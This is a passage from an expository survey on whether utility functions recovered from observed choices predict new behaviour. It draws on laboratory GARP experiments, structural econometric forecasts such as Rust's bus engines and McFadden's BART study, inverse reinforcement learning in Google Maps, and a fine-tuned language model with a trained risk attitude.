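A PAC guarantee covers new cases from the same source as the data. If only the mix of cases changes, the guarantee weakens in a predictable way. A learner with a 5% error rate could be wrong half the time if the cases it gets wrong became ten times as common. If the new cases never occurred in the original source, the guarantee places no limit on the error.

More data can make a wrong answer look more certain. In Kalouptsidi and colleagues' simulated market, assuming a scrap value of zero gave an entry cost of −0.5 instead of 9. A sample a hundred times larger would typically make the margin of error around −0.5 about ten times smaller. That margin reflects only sampling error, so it doesn't include the other entry costs that would fit the firm's choices equally well under different assumptions about scrap value.

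The tea drinker's purchases have the same limitation. As long as tea costs between one and two times as much as coffee, even a million purchases can show only that she values tea at least twice as much. If the price of tea rose to five times that of coffee, a learner who had settled on a value ratio of 2.5 would predict that she buys coffee, and one who had settled on 100 would predict tea. In fact she would buy coffee, and that one purchase would show that the ratio is between 2 and 5.

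## Evidence from people in the laboratory

Experimenters can set prices that a shop may never charge, such as tea at five times the price of coffee. They can therefore collect the varied choices that the theorems require, and then check how well a utility function fitted to some of a person's choices predicts the rest.

### Dividing points between two accounts

In the standard experiment, people repeatedly divide a budget between two accounts without knowing which one will pay out. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) ran a version online with 1,182 adults from a panel that represents Dutch-speaking households in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a person divided points between a blue account and a red account. The computer then picked one account, with equal odds, and only the points in that account counted. At the end, it picked one round at random and paid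 the person a quarter of a euro for each point that counted in that round.

The computer drew a new budget for every round. One budget might allow 60 points in blue, 30 in red, or a mixture, with each red point requiring the person to give up two blue ones. Putting everything in blue gives an even chance of 60 points or nothing, while putting 20 in each account guarantees 20. The next budget might allow more points in red than in blue. Because the budgets often cross, a careless person has many opportunities to violate GARP.

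In the experiment, the observer knows every option, the prices are random and therefore unrelated to anyone's tastes, and subjects read the odds in the instructions. Field data rarely offer this much control. A shop's prices may be high because demand is high, and the observer usually has to guess what the shopper could afford and what she expected.

### Real choices and random choices

The consistency index averaged 0.881 in this study, so on average, budgets had to shrink by about 12% to remove the violations. Choi and colleagues report that 22.8% of people satisfied GARP exactly and 45.2% scored above 0.95, a threshold Varian suggested.

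To interpret these scores, Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 people who picked a random point on each budget line. Every one of them violated GARP, so the test is strict enough to detect random choice. Their average score was 0.659, and about 5% of them scored above 0.925, compared with more than half of the real people.

A person can score perfectly and still make bad decisions. Someone who always puts everything in blue satisfies GARP, because she acts as if she wanted as many blue points as possible. But when blue is the expensive account, she may take an even chance of 30 points or nothing when she could have had an even chance of 60 or nothing. To detect this, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice, with the two colours swapped. Someone who cares only about the money and the odds should be equally happy with the mirrored choices, so all 50 choices, original and mirrored,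 should be consistent. The average score for the combined choices was only 0.733.

Consistency in an experiment also says little about consistency elsewhere. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, recruited 1,055 regular customers of a Chinese supermarket chain for a similar experiment with 22 budgets. They compared each person's score with one calculated from two years of the same person's monthly purchases of meat and vegetables:

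| | Experiment | Supermarket |
|---|---|---|
| Average consistency index | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| People with no GARP violations | 28.2% | 15.5% |
| Simulated random choosers scoring above 0.9 | 1.5% | 6.2% |
| People who pass the shuffling test | 77% | 23% |

The averages are almost the same, but people who scored well in one setting were no more likely to score well in the other. The shuffling test in the last row is harder to pass than a comparison with random choice. It takes the shares of the budget that a person spent on each good and reassigns them at random among that person's budgets, which preserves the overall pattern of spending but removes any systematic response to prices. A person passes if fewer than 5% of the shuffled versions score higher than the real choices. Most shoppers failed, so their high scores in the supermarket are weak evidence that they were weighing prices against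 stable tastes.

Choi and colleagues had taken a more optimistic view, that the index measures a general ability to make good decisions. Their evidence was that a score one standard deviation higher went with 15–19% more household wealth, even among people with similar incomes and education. Chen and colleagues suggest that there are several such abilities. In a second experiment with 302 people, scores for dividing money between risky accounts correlated at 0.41 with scores for sharing money with a stranger, and at 0.31 with scores for choosing between ham and tomatoes.

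### Fitting a utility function and testing it

To predict new choices, a researcher has to pick one of the utility functions that nearly fit the old ones. Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2018), in *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences*, tested whether the method of choosing makes a difference. They used a formula based on Gul's theory of *disappointment aversion*. If the two equally likely payoffs are *x* and *y*, and *x* is the larger, the utility is

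*γw*(*x*) + (1 − *γ*)*w*(*y*), where *γ* = 1/(2 + *β*).

The function *w* gives the utility of money, and a second parameter sets how quickly *w* flattens as payoffs rise. If *β* is zero, both payoffs get equal weight and the person maximises average utility. A positive *β* puts extra weight on the worse payoff, and a negative *β* on the better one.

Researchers usually estimate the parameters by minimising the distance between the bundles that the formula predicts and those the person chose. Halevy and colleagues instead minimised wasted money. For each choice, they calculated the smallest budget that would have bought something equally good according to the formula, and counted the rest of the budget as waste.

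The two methods can disagree. Suppose a budget allows 60 points in blue or 58 in red, and someone puts everything in red. One candidate utility function depends only on the average payoff, so it predicts 60 points in blue. Another depends only on the worse payoff, so it predicts about 29.5 points in each account. The actual choice is 83 points away from the first prediction and 41 from the second, so the second function fits better by the distance method. But under the second function, a choice that risks getting nothing is worth no more than an empty bundle, so she wasted her whole budget. Under the first, she wasted only 3.3% of it, because 58 points in blue would have given the same average payoff with less of the budget.

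Halevy and colleagues recruited 203 people, most of them students, and had each of them choose from 22 budgets. The computer immediately fitted the formula by both methods and created nine new choices for each person, each between a gamble and a sure amount, for which the two fitted functions made opposite predictions. For most people, it set the sure amount midway between the values that the two functions gave the gamble. For example, if one function valued a gamble at 20 tokens and the other at 24, the person chose between the gamble and 22 tokens.

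The waste method predicted 986 of the 1,827 choices correctly, or 54.0%. This is only slightly better than the 50% expected from chance, but the difference is unlikely to be an accident. For 103 people, one of the two methods predicted at least seven of the nine choices correctly, and for 61 of those people it was the waste method. Its advantage was greatest among the 29 people for whom both methods gave a negative *β*, where it predicted 62.5% of choices correctly. The experiment included only choices on which the two functions disagreed, so these figures don't measure how well either function predicts in general. The results show that two researchers with the same data and the same formula can recover different preferences, and that a new kind of choice can help decide between them.

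The waste measure also separates a person's inconsistency from the formula's failure to fit. Halevy and colleagues analyzed data from an earlier experiment, in which the formula described one inconsistent person's preferences better than those of a person who satisfied GARP perfectly. The best version of the formula implied waste of 13.2% for the consistent person. For the inconsistent person, whose choices contained 114 violations, it implied waste of only 5.6%, and about half of that was inconsistency that no utility function could have avoided.

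A simple formula may still be good enough for prediction. Zrill (2024), in *(Non-)Parametric Recoverability of Preferences and Choice Prediction*, compared a popular formula for choice under risk with bounds that assume no formula, and found that the formula predicted almost as well.

Another way to judge a formula is to ask how much room it leaves for improvement. Different people value the same gamble differently, so no model that sees only the gamble can predict every answer. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a measure called *completeness*:

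(naive error − model's error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error).

The naive error comes from a crude rule, such as valuing every gamble at its average payoff. If that error is 10, the lowest achievable error is 6 and the model's error is 7, the model is 75% complete. Researchers can estimate the lowest achievable error with a flexible machine-learning algorithm. Liang cites several laboratory data sets, including choices between gambles with two or three outcomes, on which economic models are nearly complete.

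### Predicting one group from another

The tests above all use new choices by the same people, or by people in the same experiment. In *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2023) examined how well a model fitted to one experiment predicts the results of another. They collected data on 44 groups of people from 14 published papers, with 72 to 8,906 observations per group. Each observation records a lottery with two possible prizes and its *certainty equivalent*, the sure payment that a person considered as good as the lottery.

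They compared two economic models with two flexible algorithms. The simpler economic model is expected utility, with one parameter for aversion to risk. The other is *cumulative prospect theory*, which gives a lottery that pays *z*₁ with probability *p* and *z*₂ otherwise the value

*q*(*p*) *v*(*z*₁) + (1 − *q*(*p*)) *v*(*z*₂), where *q*(*p*) = *dp*ᶜ / (*dp*ᶜ + (1 − *p*)ᶜ).

The function *v* can treat gains and losses differently, and *q* allows for people misjudging probabilities. For example, if *c* is 0.5 and *d* is 1, a 1% chance counts as about 9%. The model has four parameters in all. The flexible algorithms contain no theory of how people value risk. They were kernel regression, which predicts from similar lotteries in the data, and a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

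When Andrews and colleagues fitted and tested the models within the same group, each flexible algorithm beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, but by a small margin. On average, the error was 1.06 times the random forest's for prospect theory and 1.21 times for expected utility.

They then fitted each model to one group and used it to predict another, for every possible pair. Write *E*(*A*, *B*) for a model's typical error in group *B* after fitting it to group *A*. This is the *transfer error*. Since some groups are harder to predict than others, Andrews and colleagues also calculated two ratios:

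- The *normalised transfer error* is *E*(*A*, *B*) divided by the smallest error that any of the models achieves when fitted to group *B* itself.
- The *transfer deterioration* is *E*(*A*, *B*) divided by the same model's error when fitted to group *B*.

If a model fitted to group *A* misses by $6 in group *B*, and the best model fitted to *B* misses by $4, the normalised transfer error is 1.5.

The ranking was now reversed. The middle 90% of normalised transfer errors ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Both models sometimes transferred almost perfectly, but the random forest's failures were much worse. Refitting to the new group would also have improved the random forest more.

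Andrews and colleagues found that the economic models had an advantage only when the lotteries changed. This is evidence against the obvious explanation that the flexible algorithms transferred poorly because they had learned the quirks of particular groups. Thirty of the groups came from a single study that offered people in 30 countries almost the same 27 lotteries. When the researchers repeated the analysis with only these groups, the ranges of transfer errors were nearly identical for all the models, so differences between people hurt every model about equally.

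Their example shows why. Suppose the only observation is that people value an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3. Expected utility can fit this exactly, and so can a decision tree that predicts $3 for everything. If another group values the same lottery at $4, both models are wrong by $1. Then suppose a new lottery pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. The fitted expected-utility model predicts just under $11, but the tree still predicts $3. Under either economic model, the value of a lottery must lie between its two prizes, whatever the parameters. A random forest doesn't have this constraint, and because it averages values it has seen, it cannot predict one above the highest in its data.

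The lotteries alone predicted much of the random forest's disadvantage. In three groups, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. A simple rule fitted to the results predicted that the random forest's error would be 5.47 times prospect theory's after training on one of these three groups, and 1.43 times after training on any other group.

It is uncertain how far the finding extends beyond these lotteries. Psychologists and economists developed prospect theory by studying choices of this kind, so a new formula for another kind of behaviour might not transfer as well. The flexible algorithms learned from only one group at a time, and the gap narrowed when Andrews and colleagues trained them on three. An algorithm trained on a wide enough range of lotteries would need to extrapolate less. The published ranges are forecasts for new groups that resemble the existing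 44, and Andrews and colleagues warn that the period after a change in government policy is unlikely to resemble the period before it in this way.

Even a successful transfer doesn't identify anyone's utility function. The study fitted one set of parameters to each group, although people within a group valued the same lottery differently. The fitted function describes a typical response, which may not match any one person's preferences.

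### Training a forecasting model on consistent choices

Training data generated from economic theory can also improve a flexible model. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) fine-tuned Chronos-2, a general-purpose forecasting model from Amazon, on the purchases of 50,000 artificial consumers. A program generated each purchase by drawing random bundles that used up the whole budget until one kept the consumer's record consistent with GARP. This method produces consumers with a wide variety of tastes without requiring a formula for utility.

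Aguiar and Kashaev tested the model on 154 real people who had each divided 50 budgets among three assets in an earlier experiment. The model received a person's first 35 choices and the prices of the later budgets, and had to predict what the person would choose. The table shows the average distance between the predicted and actual bundles:

| Prediction method | Next choice | Next 15 choices |
|---|---|---|
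| Random bundle within the budget | 31.48 | 29.95 |
| Chronos-2 without the extra training | 20.53 | 17.29 |
| Chronos-2 with the extra training | 14.09 | 14.23 |

The extra training reduced the error in predicting the next choice by 31%, and the error over the next 15 choices by 18%. The first figure is based on only one choice per person, so the second is probably more reliable. The training helped even though only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP, which means most of them were less consistent than the artificial people. Over the next ten choices, predictions improved for 121 people and got worse for 33.

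It is less clear that GARP was the reason. The artificial consumers also spent their whole budgets and bought amounts that depended on prices, patterns that a general-purpose forecasting model may not have learned. Aguiar and Kashaev didn't test a version trained on artificial consumers who spent their budgets in the same way but violated GARP. Gauthier and colleagues proved that predicting purchases doesn't require the shopper to be maximising anything. The retrained model also produces forecasts without estimating a utility function, so its success doesn't show what each person wanted.

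### Time, stakes and rival explanations

Experimental sessions are too short to show whether preferences last for years. Halevy and colleagues' sessions, for instance, lasted about 45 minutes. The supermarket records give some reason to doubt that preferences are so stable. When Chen and colleagues compared customers' consistency scores between years from 2018 to 2021, the correlations were only 0.11 to 0.19. A person's tastes could be more stable than her consistency score, but testing that would require fitting a utility function to her choices and using it to predict what she chose years later.

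The stakes are also small, which makes it hard to extend the results to large decisions. Nobody in the Dutch experiment could win more than €25, yet many people accepted considerably lower average winnings to avoid risk. On the first budget described above, someone who puts 20 points in each account gets €5 for certain, while putting everything in blue would average €7.50. Suppose she has savings of €100,000 and her utility is the logarithm of her total wealth. She would then pay less than a tenth of a cent to avoid the risk of the blue account, so she should put everything in it. A utility function that explains her cautious choice must either treat the winnings separately from her savings or imply extreme caution about large sums.

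Some explanations make identical predictions in this design, however many budgets the experimenter offers. If *β* is 0.5 in Halevy and colleagues' formula, the better payoff has a weight of 0.4 and the worse one 0.6. The person may know the odds are even but find disappointment painful, or she may act as if the worse outcome had a 60% chance. Chen and colleagues note that with only two equally likely outcomes, the disappointment model is equivalent to one in which people distort probabilities. Gambles with more outcomes could help distinguish the two models.

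Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by de Clippel and colleagues, who found that people whose choices look like utility maximisation often follow simple rules that produce the same pattern. For instance, someone who always splits her money evenly between the accounts may be extremely averse to risk or may just want to finish quickly. An adviser choosing her pension should respect an aversion to risk, but has no reason to copy a rule she used only to save time.

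## Evidence from field data and real changes

Field data let researchers study choices about work, schooling and travel that affect people for years. The strongest field test of a structural model is to estimate it before a change, record its forecast and compare the forecast with what happens. Recording the forecast first matters because a researcher who knows the outcome may adjust the model, even unintentionally, to match it.

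Few changes suit such a test. Galiani and Pantano recommend using some of the trustworthy variation in the data to estimate the model and the rest to test it. A simpler statistical forecast is also a useful benchmark, since there is little reason to accept a structural model's extra assumptions if it predicts no better.

### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

The standard example of a structural model of decisions over time is in John Rust's 1987 paper *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*. Rust modeled the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and chose each month whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. Rust had about ten years of monthly records of mileage and replacements.

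In the model, an engine with mileage *x* costs *c*(*x*) to run for a month. Replacing it costs *R* and resets the mileage to zero. The payoffs, each with a random shock that Zurcher sees and the researcher doesn't, are

keep: −*c*(*x*) + shock

replace: −*R* − *c*(0) + shock.

Rust estimated *R*, the rate at which running costs rise with mileage, and the probabilities of different monthly mileages. He assumed the rest:

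- Zurcher minimises expected discounted costs and knows how quickly buses accumulate miles.
- Running costs rise in a straight line with mileage.
- The monthly discount factor is 0.9999.
- The shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution.

For the 104 buses in his main estimates, *R* was 9.76, in units of the shocks' noise level. After 200,000 miles, an engine cost only about 0.1 more per month to run than a new one. Saving 0.1 in the current month would not justify paying 9.76, so the model explains replacements mainly by the savings in later months.

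Rust also estimated a version in which Zurcher ignores the future. *R* fell to 7.31, and the extra monthly cost at 200,000 miles rose to 2.8, about 27 times the forward-looking estimate. The forward-looking version fitted significantly better, but only under the straight-line assumption. If running costs could take any value at each mileage, either discount factor would fit.

The model was meant to predict how many engines the company would buy at other prices. The price had varied too little for a researcher to measure the response directly, so the model estimates it from the response to mileage, since higher running costs and a cheaper replacement both make replacing an engine more attractive.

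Pakes (2025), in *Structural Analysis of Market Counterfactuals*, objects that dynamic models often require calculations that decision makers are unlikely to be able to do. Rust's model could predict well even if Zurcher never solved its equations, but if he followed a rule of thumb, he might not have adjusted it to a new price the way the model assumes he would.

### How much depends on the shocks

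Researchers usually choose the Gumbel distribution because it makes the calculations easy. Christensen and Connault (2019), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, point out that this choice affects a forecast twice, first when researchers estimate the costs and again when they predict behaviour under the new conditions.

A simplified example shows the size of the problem. Suppose an owner who considers only the current month replaces 1% of engines at one mileage and 2% at a higher one. A model with Gumbel shocks and a model with normally distributed shocks can both fit these rates exactly. The table shows what each predicts if the owner receives a subsidy for replacing engines, measured against the difference in running costs between the two mileages:

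| Replacement rate at the higher mileage | Gumbel shocks | Normal shocks |
|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 2% | 2% |
| Subsidy equal to the cost difference | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Subsidy five times the cost difference | 41% | 24% |

The forecasts are nearly the same for the small subsidy. The large subsidy puts the owner far outside the observed range, where the forecast depends on the assumed shape of the distribution.

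Christensen and Connault (2023) developed a way to measure this dependence. The researcher sets a maximum distance from the Gumbel distribution and finds the smallest and largest answers that fit the data under any distribution within that distance. Even small distances can matter because, near the Gumbel distribution, the range of answers grows with the square root of the distance. A limit a hundred times stricter therefore makes the range only ten times narrower.

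Christensen and Connault applied the method to a welfare question in Rust's model. The *Supplement to "Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness"* (2023) reports that confidence ranges allowing for other distributions were not materially wider than those under the Gumbel assumption. This suggests that sampling error mattered at least as much for that question as the shape of the shocks. The finding doesn't extend to every question about the buses, and Christensen and Connault warn that predicted choice probabilities may be especially sensitive because these probabilities can depend on rare shocks on which the data contain little information.

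Christensen and Connault's other application, on how much finishing college instead of leaving with some college education improves a person's prospects in marriage, was less reassuring. With the model's other parameters fixed at their original estimates, allowing large departures from the Gumbel distribution gave ranges for this effect that included zero in every age group. When those parameters could adjust to each distribution, a distance of only 0.01 from the Gumbel gave ranges about as wide. Shifting a normal distribution by about a seventh of its standard deviation moves it a distance of roughly 0.01.

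### San Francisco's new trains

In the early 1970s Daniel McFadden and his colleagues forecast how many commuters would use BART, the San Francisco area's new rail system. They had no data on choices involving BART, so they described each way of travelling by attributes such as cost and travel time. They used commuters' choices between cars and buses to estimate how much weight commuters gave each attribute, and could then calculate the appeal of a train from its attributes.

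McFadden compared the forecasts with the choices of 631 commuters after BART had opened, and reported the results in his Nobel lecture in 2000:

| Way of travelling to work | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% |

The official forecast, from a statistical model of total traffic between areas, was that BART would carry 15% of commuters. McFadden's model clearly did better, though he said his team had been lucky to get so close, given the margin of error.

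The model was much less accurate about individuals. Its average predicted probability of taking BART was 29% for the people who actually took it and 5% for everyone else. Its errors about who would ride largely cancelled out in the total.

The softmax formula may have caused some of the error. It assumes that a new option reduces a commuter's use of every existing option by the same proportion. Suppose someone drives for 80% of trips and takes the bus for 20%, and BART then attracts 10% of the trips. The formula predicts 72% driving and 18% bus. If the commuter sees the train as a better bus, the true figures might be nearer 80% and 10%. McFadden's forecast erred in this direction, overestimating the number of bus riders and underestimating the number of people driving alone. Errors in the estimated travel times could have produced the same pattern, and we can't tell the two explanations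 apart by comparing totals.

### School subsidies in Mexico

In the late 1990s Mexico's Progresa programme began paying poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. The government randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to start first and used the other 186 as a control group. In 1998 the monthly payment rose with the child's grade, from 70 pesos in the third year of primary school to 225 pesos for boys and 255 for girls in the third year of secondary school.

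Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin estimated a model of parents' decisions about schooling and family size from data on families that had not received a school subsidy. Children's wages varied in those data, and a family that sends a child to school gives up what the child could have earned. If a 13-year-old could earn 600 pesos a month, a subsidy of 200 reduces the cost of schooling to 400, the same as in a village where children earn 400. The model could therefore treat the subsidy as a fall in children's wages, with an adjustment for its effect on family income.

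Todd and Wolpin reported in 2006 that the predicted effects on attendance tracked the effects measured in the trial. Because they compared the predictions with the trial results, the comparison doesn't show whether a simpler forecast based on wages would have done as well. Randomisation made families in the two groups of villages alike on average, so the researchers didn't have to predict which kinds of families would be eligible. Any gap between the predicted and measured effects would therefore have to come from the model or from chance.

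Todd and Wolpin knew the trial's results could be used to check their work, but those results were already available when they published. Their test therefore depends on keeping the outcome data out of the estimation. McFadden's forecast didn't need this safeguard because he made it before the outcome occurred.

### Boston's school-choice reform

Boston's school district used to divide the city into three large zones, and most families applied to schools in their own zone. In 2013 the district was considering several plans to change which schools each family could apply to, and it asked Parag Pathak and Peng Shi to forecast their effects. The district chose a plan that gives each family a list of schools based on its home address. Before the change took effect, Pathak and Shi published forecasts of outcomes such as how far children would travel and how many would be left without a place.

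Researchers used structural models to estimate how families weigh a school's distance and other characteristics. They also made forecasts with a simple ad hoc model, and later compared both sets of forecasts with what happened in two entry grades. In one grade, the simple model did as well as the structural ones.

Most of the structural models' inconsistent performance came from errors in predicting who would apply. When Pathak and Shi replaced the predicted applicants with the actual ones, the structural models beat the simple one at predicting both families' choices and the outcomes the district cared about. This is good evidence that the estimated preferences carried over to the new lists of schools. But the district had to decide before it knew who would apply, so the original comparison better measures how useful the complete forecasts were.

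### What a correct forecast leaves untested

A correct forecast tests a model only for the change that occurred. In Kalouptsidi and colleagues' simulated market, for example, the models that were wrong about a percentage subsidy would still have correctly forecast the effects of a fixed entry subsidy.

The same caution applies to the Mexican study. Todd and Wolpin used their model to design a different payment schedule, which they predicted would raise schooling more at a similar cost. The trial provides some support for this forecast, because both schedules work by changing the cost of attending school. It provides much less evidence about the effect of building more schools, which would change the journey to school and perhaps the quality of teaching.

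A successful forecast of behaviour also doesn't test a model's conclusions about welfare. BART's passenger numbers, for example, don't measure how much better off the train made its riders.

Many influential counterfactuals have never been tested this way. Gillingham and colleagues, for example, simulated a combination of car taxes that Denmark hadn't tried. Rawat and Rust compare such simulations, which are faster and cheaper than trying a policy on the public, to crash tests. The comparison is apt only if the simulated market responds as the real one would. In the Danish study, the model has to predict what people want from a car, how they would trade in their cars, and how second-hand prices would adjust. An error in any of these could change the estimated benefits to Danish citizens.

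A good fit to current conditions is weak evidence for such a forecast. Pakes describes a test using Thomas Wollmann's model of the market for commercial trucks. The model predicts each truck's markup, the amount by which its price exceeds its cost, from the competition it faces. If the model is right, a predicted markup that is $1 higher should go with a price that is $1 higher, after allowing for differences in cost. The estimated price difference was $0.92, with a standard error of $0.31, and the full equation explained 86% of the variation in prices. But for a vehicle whose characteristics stayed the same, competition explained only about half of the variation in price over time. A government considering a merger or a new tax needs to know how the prices of such unchanged products will move.

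Different assumptions can also lead to very different estimates from the same field data. Pakes and his colleagues studied a subsidised health insurance programme in Massachusetts, where many people kept their plan after its price rose. They may have liked the plan or found switching too much trouble. To separate these explanations, the researchers assumed that each person's taste for each plan stayed the same over a few years. Comparing a person's choices across years then cancels out those tastes, leaving the effects of prices and past choices. They estimated that switching cost between $78 and $450, while earlier estimates from the same data were well over $1,000. The lower estimate implies that many more people would move to a cheaper plan, but the comparison of estimates doesn't test either forecast against a later price change.

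### Route preferences in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) applies inverse reinforcement learning to far more data than these studies had. Its reward function has 360 million parameters and was trained on 110 million trips across a road network with about 200 million states. The model assigns a reward to each road segment, and the app can then find the route with the highest total reward between any two places without learning a separate policy for each destination.

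The reported 16–24% gain in route quality is a gain in how often the recommended route exactly matched the one a traveller took. The baseline was an existing method that chose the fastest route after adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6% of trips, a 16% relative increase. The 24% figure is for mopeds and other two-wheelers, which the researchers tested only in nine metropolitan areas.

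An exact match is strict enough that a route differing by one side street counts as wrong. On a measure of how much the predicted and actual routes overlapped, the worldwide score rose from 0.69 to 0.72. The new algorithm itself contributed little to the gain. Older inverse reinforcement learning methods with the same kind of reward function did almost as well. In the test areas, the new algorithm matched 50.3% of driving routes, compared with 50.1% for the next-best method.

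The researchers tested generalisation by training the model on trips from some dates in a two-week period and testing it on trips from other dates, so the roads and travellers' habits were nearly the same in both sets. Accuracy fell when they applied a model trained in one region to another, which they attribute to local differences in preferences.

Many of the parameters also describe particular roads rather than general tastes. In the test areas, the hand-tuned method matched 42.7% of driving routes. A simple reward function based on general features, such as travel time and road type, raised this to 45.5%, and a neural network using such features reached 46.3%. Reaching 50.3% required a separate adjustment for every road segment. More than half of the gain therefore came from adjustments that couldn't help with a newly built road.

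Some of these adjustments correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model learned a large bonus for it. The bonus improves the recommendations, but it doesn't show that drivers like the gate. If someone corrected the map and left the bonus in place, the app might send too many people down that road.

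The trips came from people using the app for navigation. Some presumably took a route because the app suggested it, so their choices may partly reflect earlier recommendations. Matching past trips can't show whether the new routes were faster or more satisfying, but a trial that randomly assigned travellers to the old or new routes could measure this.

### What Twitter users value

A recommendation system can predict what people will click on without any information about whether they are glad they did. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, tried to estimate which notifications Twitter users valued, using three days of data from millions of users. They assumed that nobody who pressed the "See less often" button on a notification valued it, and used this assumption to interpret other behaviour.

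The simplest version of the method treats dismissed notifications as typical of all notifications that users don't value. Suppose users value half of their notifications, and follow a link in 15% of all notifications but only 5% of those they dismiss. They must then follow a link in 25% of the notifications they value, so a followed link implies an 83% chance that the user valued the notification.

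This reasoning fails when people have to look at something before they can reject it. Suppose users don't value half of their notifications, and they open 30% of all notifications but 70% of those they dismiss. If the dismissed notifications were typical of the half that users don't value, users would open 35% of all notifications from that half alone, more than the 30% they open in total. The method would then assign a negative probability to opening a valued notification. Milli and colleagues' simplest model produced negative values for almost every behaviour.

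They then built a model that recognised that some actions require others, such as opening a tweet before replying to it. It still treated most behaviour as a sign that the user did *not* value the notification. The results became plausible only when they also allowed opening or clicking on a notification to make a dismissal more likely:

| Behaviour | Estimated chance of value without this link | With this link |
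|---|---|---|
| Clicking on the notification | 32% | 65% |
| Watching a video | 25% | 77% |
| Following a link | 32% | 84% |
| Replying | 57% | 93% |

The percentages depend on further assumptions. Milli and colleagues assumed that users valued half of the notifications overall. They estimated how often people open notifications they value by comparing notifications sent at random with ones chosen by an algorithm, assuming that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. The order of the behaviours is therefore more informative than the exact figures.

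Milli and colleagues discussed five kinds of evidence that could support such a measure and tested one of them, whether the relationships within the model make sense. The final model passed this test. For instance, spending a long time in the app was a stronger sign of value when the notification had brought the user there than when the user was already in the app. But the researchers had added the link between opening and dismissing after an earlier model gave implausible results, so the plausibility of the final results is not an independent test.

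Researchers could also check whether the available behaviours capture enough of what "value" means, since people sometimes "favourite" a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation. They could ask users why they act as they do, and compare the estimates with survey answers about what users value. Twitter could also use the measure to choose notifications and see whether more people complained or left.

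## Evidence from simulated agents and language models

Experimenters who program an agent can check their estimate of its objective against the reward function they wrote. Field data never include a record of what people wanted, so even a successful forecast doesn't verify the estimated objective.

### Agents with a known objective

Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that researchers who work with simulators control how their data are generated and can easily produce millions of histories. They can therefore separate errors that shrink with more data from errors that don't. More data would have improved Liu and Lin's simulated estimates of the discount factor, but it would not have corrected the entry cost estimates in Kalouptsidi and colleagues' simulated market, which were wrong because of a false assumption about another payoff.

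Assuming the wrong planner can have the same effect. Suppose an experimenter programs an agent that can walk along a corridor to a goal. Reaching the goal earns 10 points and each step loses 1, but the agent plans only three steps ahead. It walks to the goal from up to three steps away. From farther away, it stays put because the goal is beyond its planning range. An observer who assumes perfect planning concludes that the goal is worth between 3 and 4 points. The observer would reach the same conclusion if the goal were worth 1,000, and more recordings from the same corridor wouldn't correct the error.

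The error matters once the costs change. If each step costs 2, the observer predicts that the agent will walk one step to the goal but not two. In fact it still walks three, because the goal is worth more than the 6 it costs to get there. An observer who knew about the three-step limit would have inferred only that the goal is worth at least 3. This inference is less precise but true, and it leaves open whether the agent will walk two or three steps at the higher cost.

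### A planted attitude to risk

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, checked a recovered objective against a known one in a language model. They started with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and fine-tuned it, which means training it further to change its behaviour. Each question described two portfolios, A and B, by their expected return *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, both in per cent. The model had to answer with one letter. Buchanan and Foster wanted it to choose as if the utility of a portfolio were

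*μ* − *β*(*μ*² + *σ*²),

where a higher *β* means a stronger aversion to risk.

Language models suit this kind of test because the way they make their final choice is known. A model computes a score for every word or letter it could produce next, then samples one with probabilities given by the softmax formula. When a model answers with a single letter, softmax is therefore the actual choice rule, whereas for people it is an assumption. Anyone with the model's weights can also read the scores directly instead of estimating them from repeated choices.

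The training pushed the difference between the scores for A and B towards *κ* times the difference in utility, where *κ* sets how strongly choices respond to utility. Buchanan and Foster trained one version to be almost indifferent to risk and another to be more cautious, and then estimated *β* from portfolio pairs that they had not used in training:

| Target *β* | Estimated *β* | Standard error |
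|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.000087 | 0.000003 |
| 0.0045 | 0.004560 | 0.000017 |

The estimates miss their targets by 13% and 1.3%, or about 4.3 and 3.5 standard errors. With these standard errors, both targets lie outside the 95% confidence intervals, although Buchanan and Foster write that both lie inside. The misses are still small compared with the difference between the two versions.

Suppose a safer portfolio returns 10% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and a riskier one returns 14% with a standard deviation of 40%. The fitted parameters imply that the nearly indifferent version picks the riskier portfolio 98% of the time, the cautious version 9%, and the original model 40%. The original model has the highest estimated risk aversion of the three (*β* = 0.0091), but its choices are much noisier (*κ* = 0.04, compared with 1.00 and 0.72 for the other two), so its risk aversion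 has only a weak effect on what it chooses. An observer who only counted risky choices would wrongly conclude that the original model was less averse to risk than the cautious version.

This was a favourable test, because the estimation used the same formula as the training and the new questions had the same form as the old ones. It shows that recovery works when the observer's assumptions are right, but not whether a model trained to make cautious portfolio choices would also choose cautiously in other areas, such as insurance.

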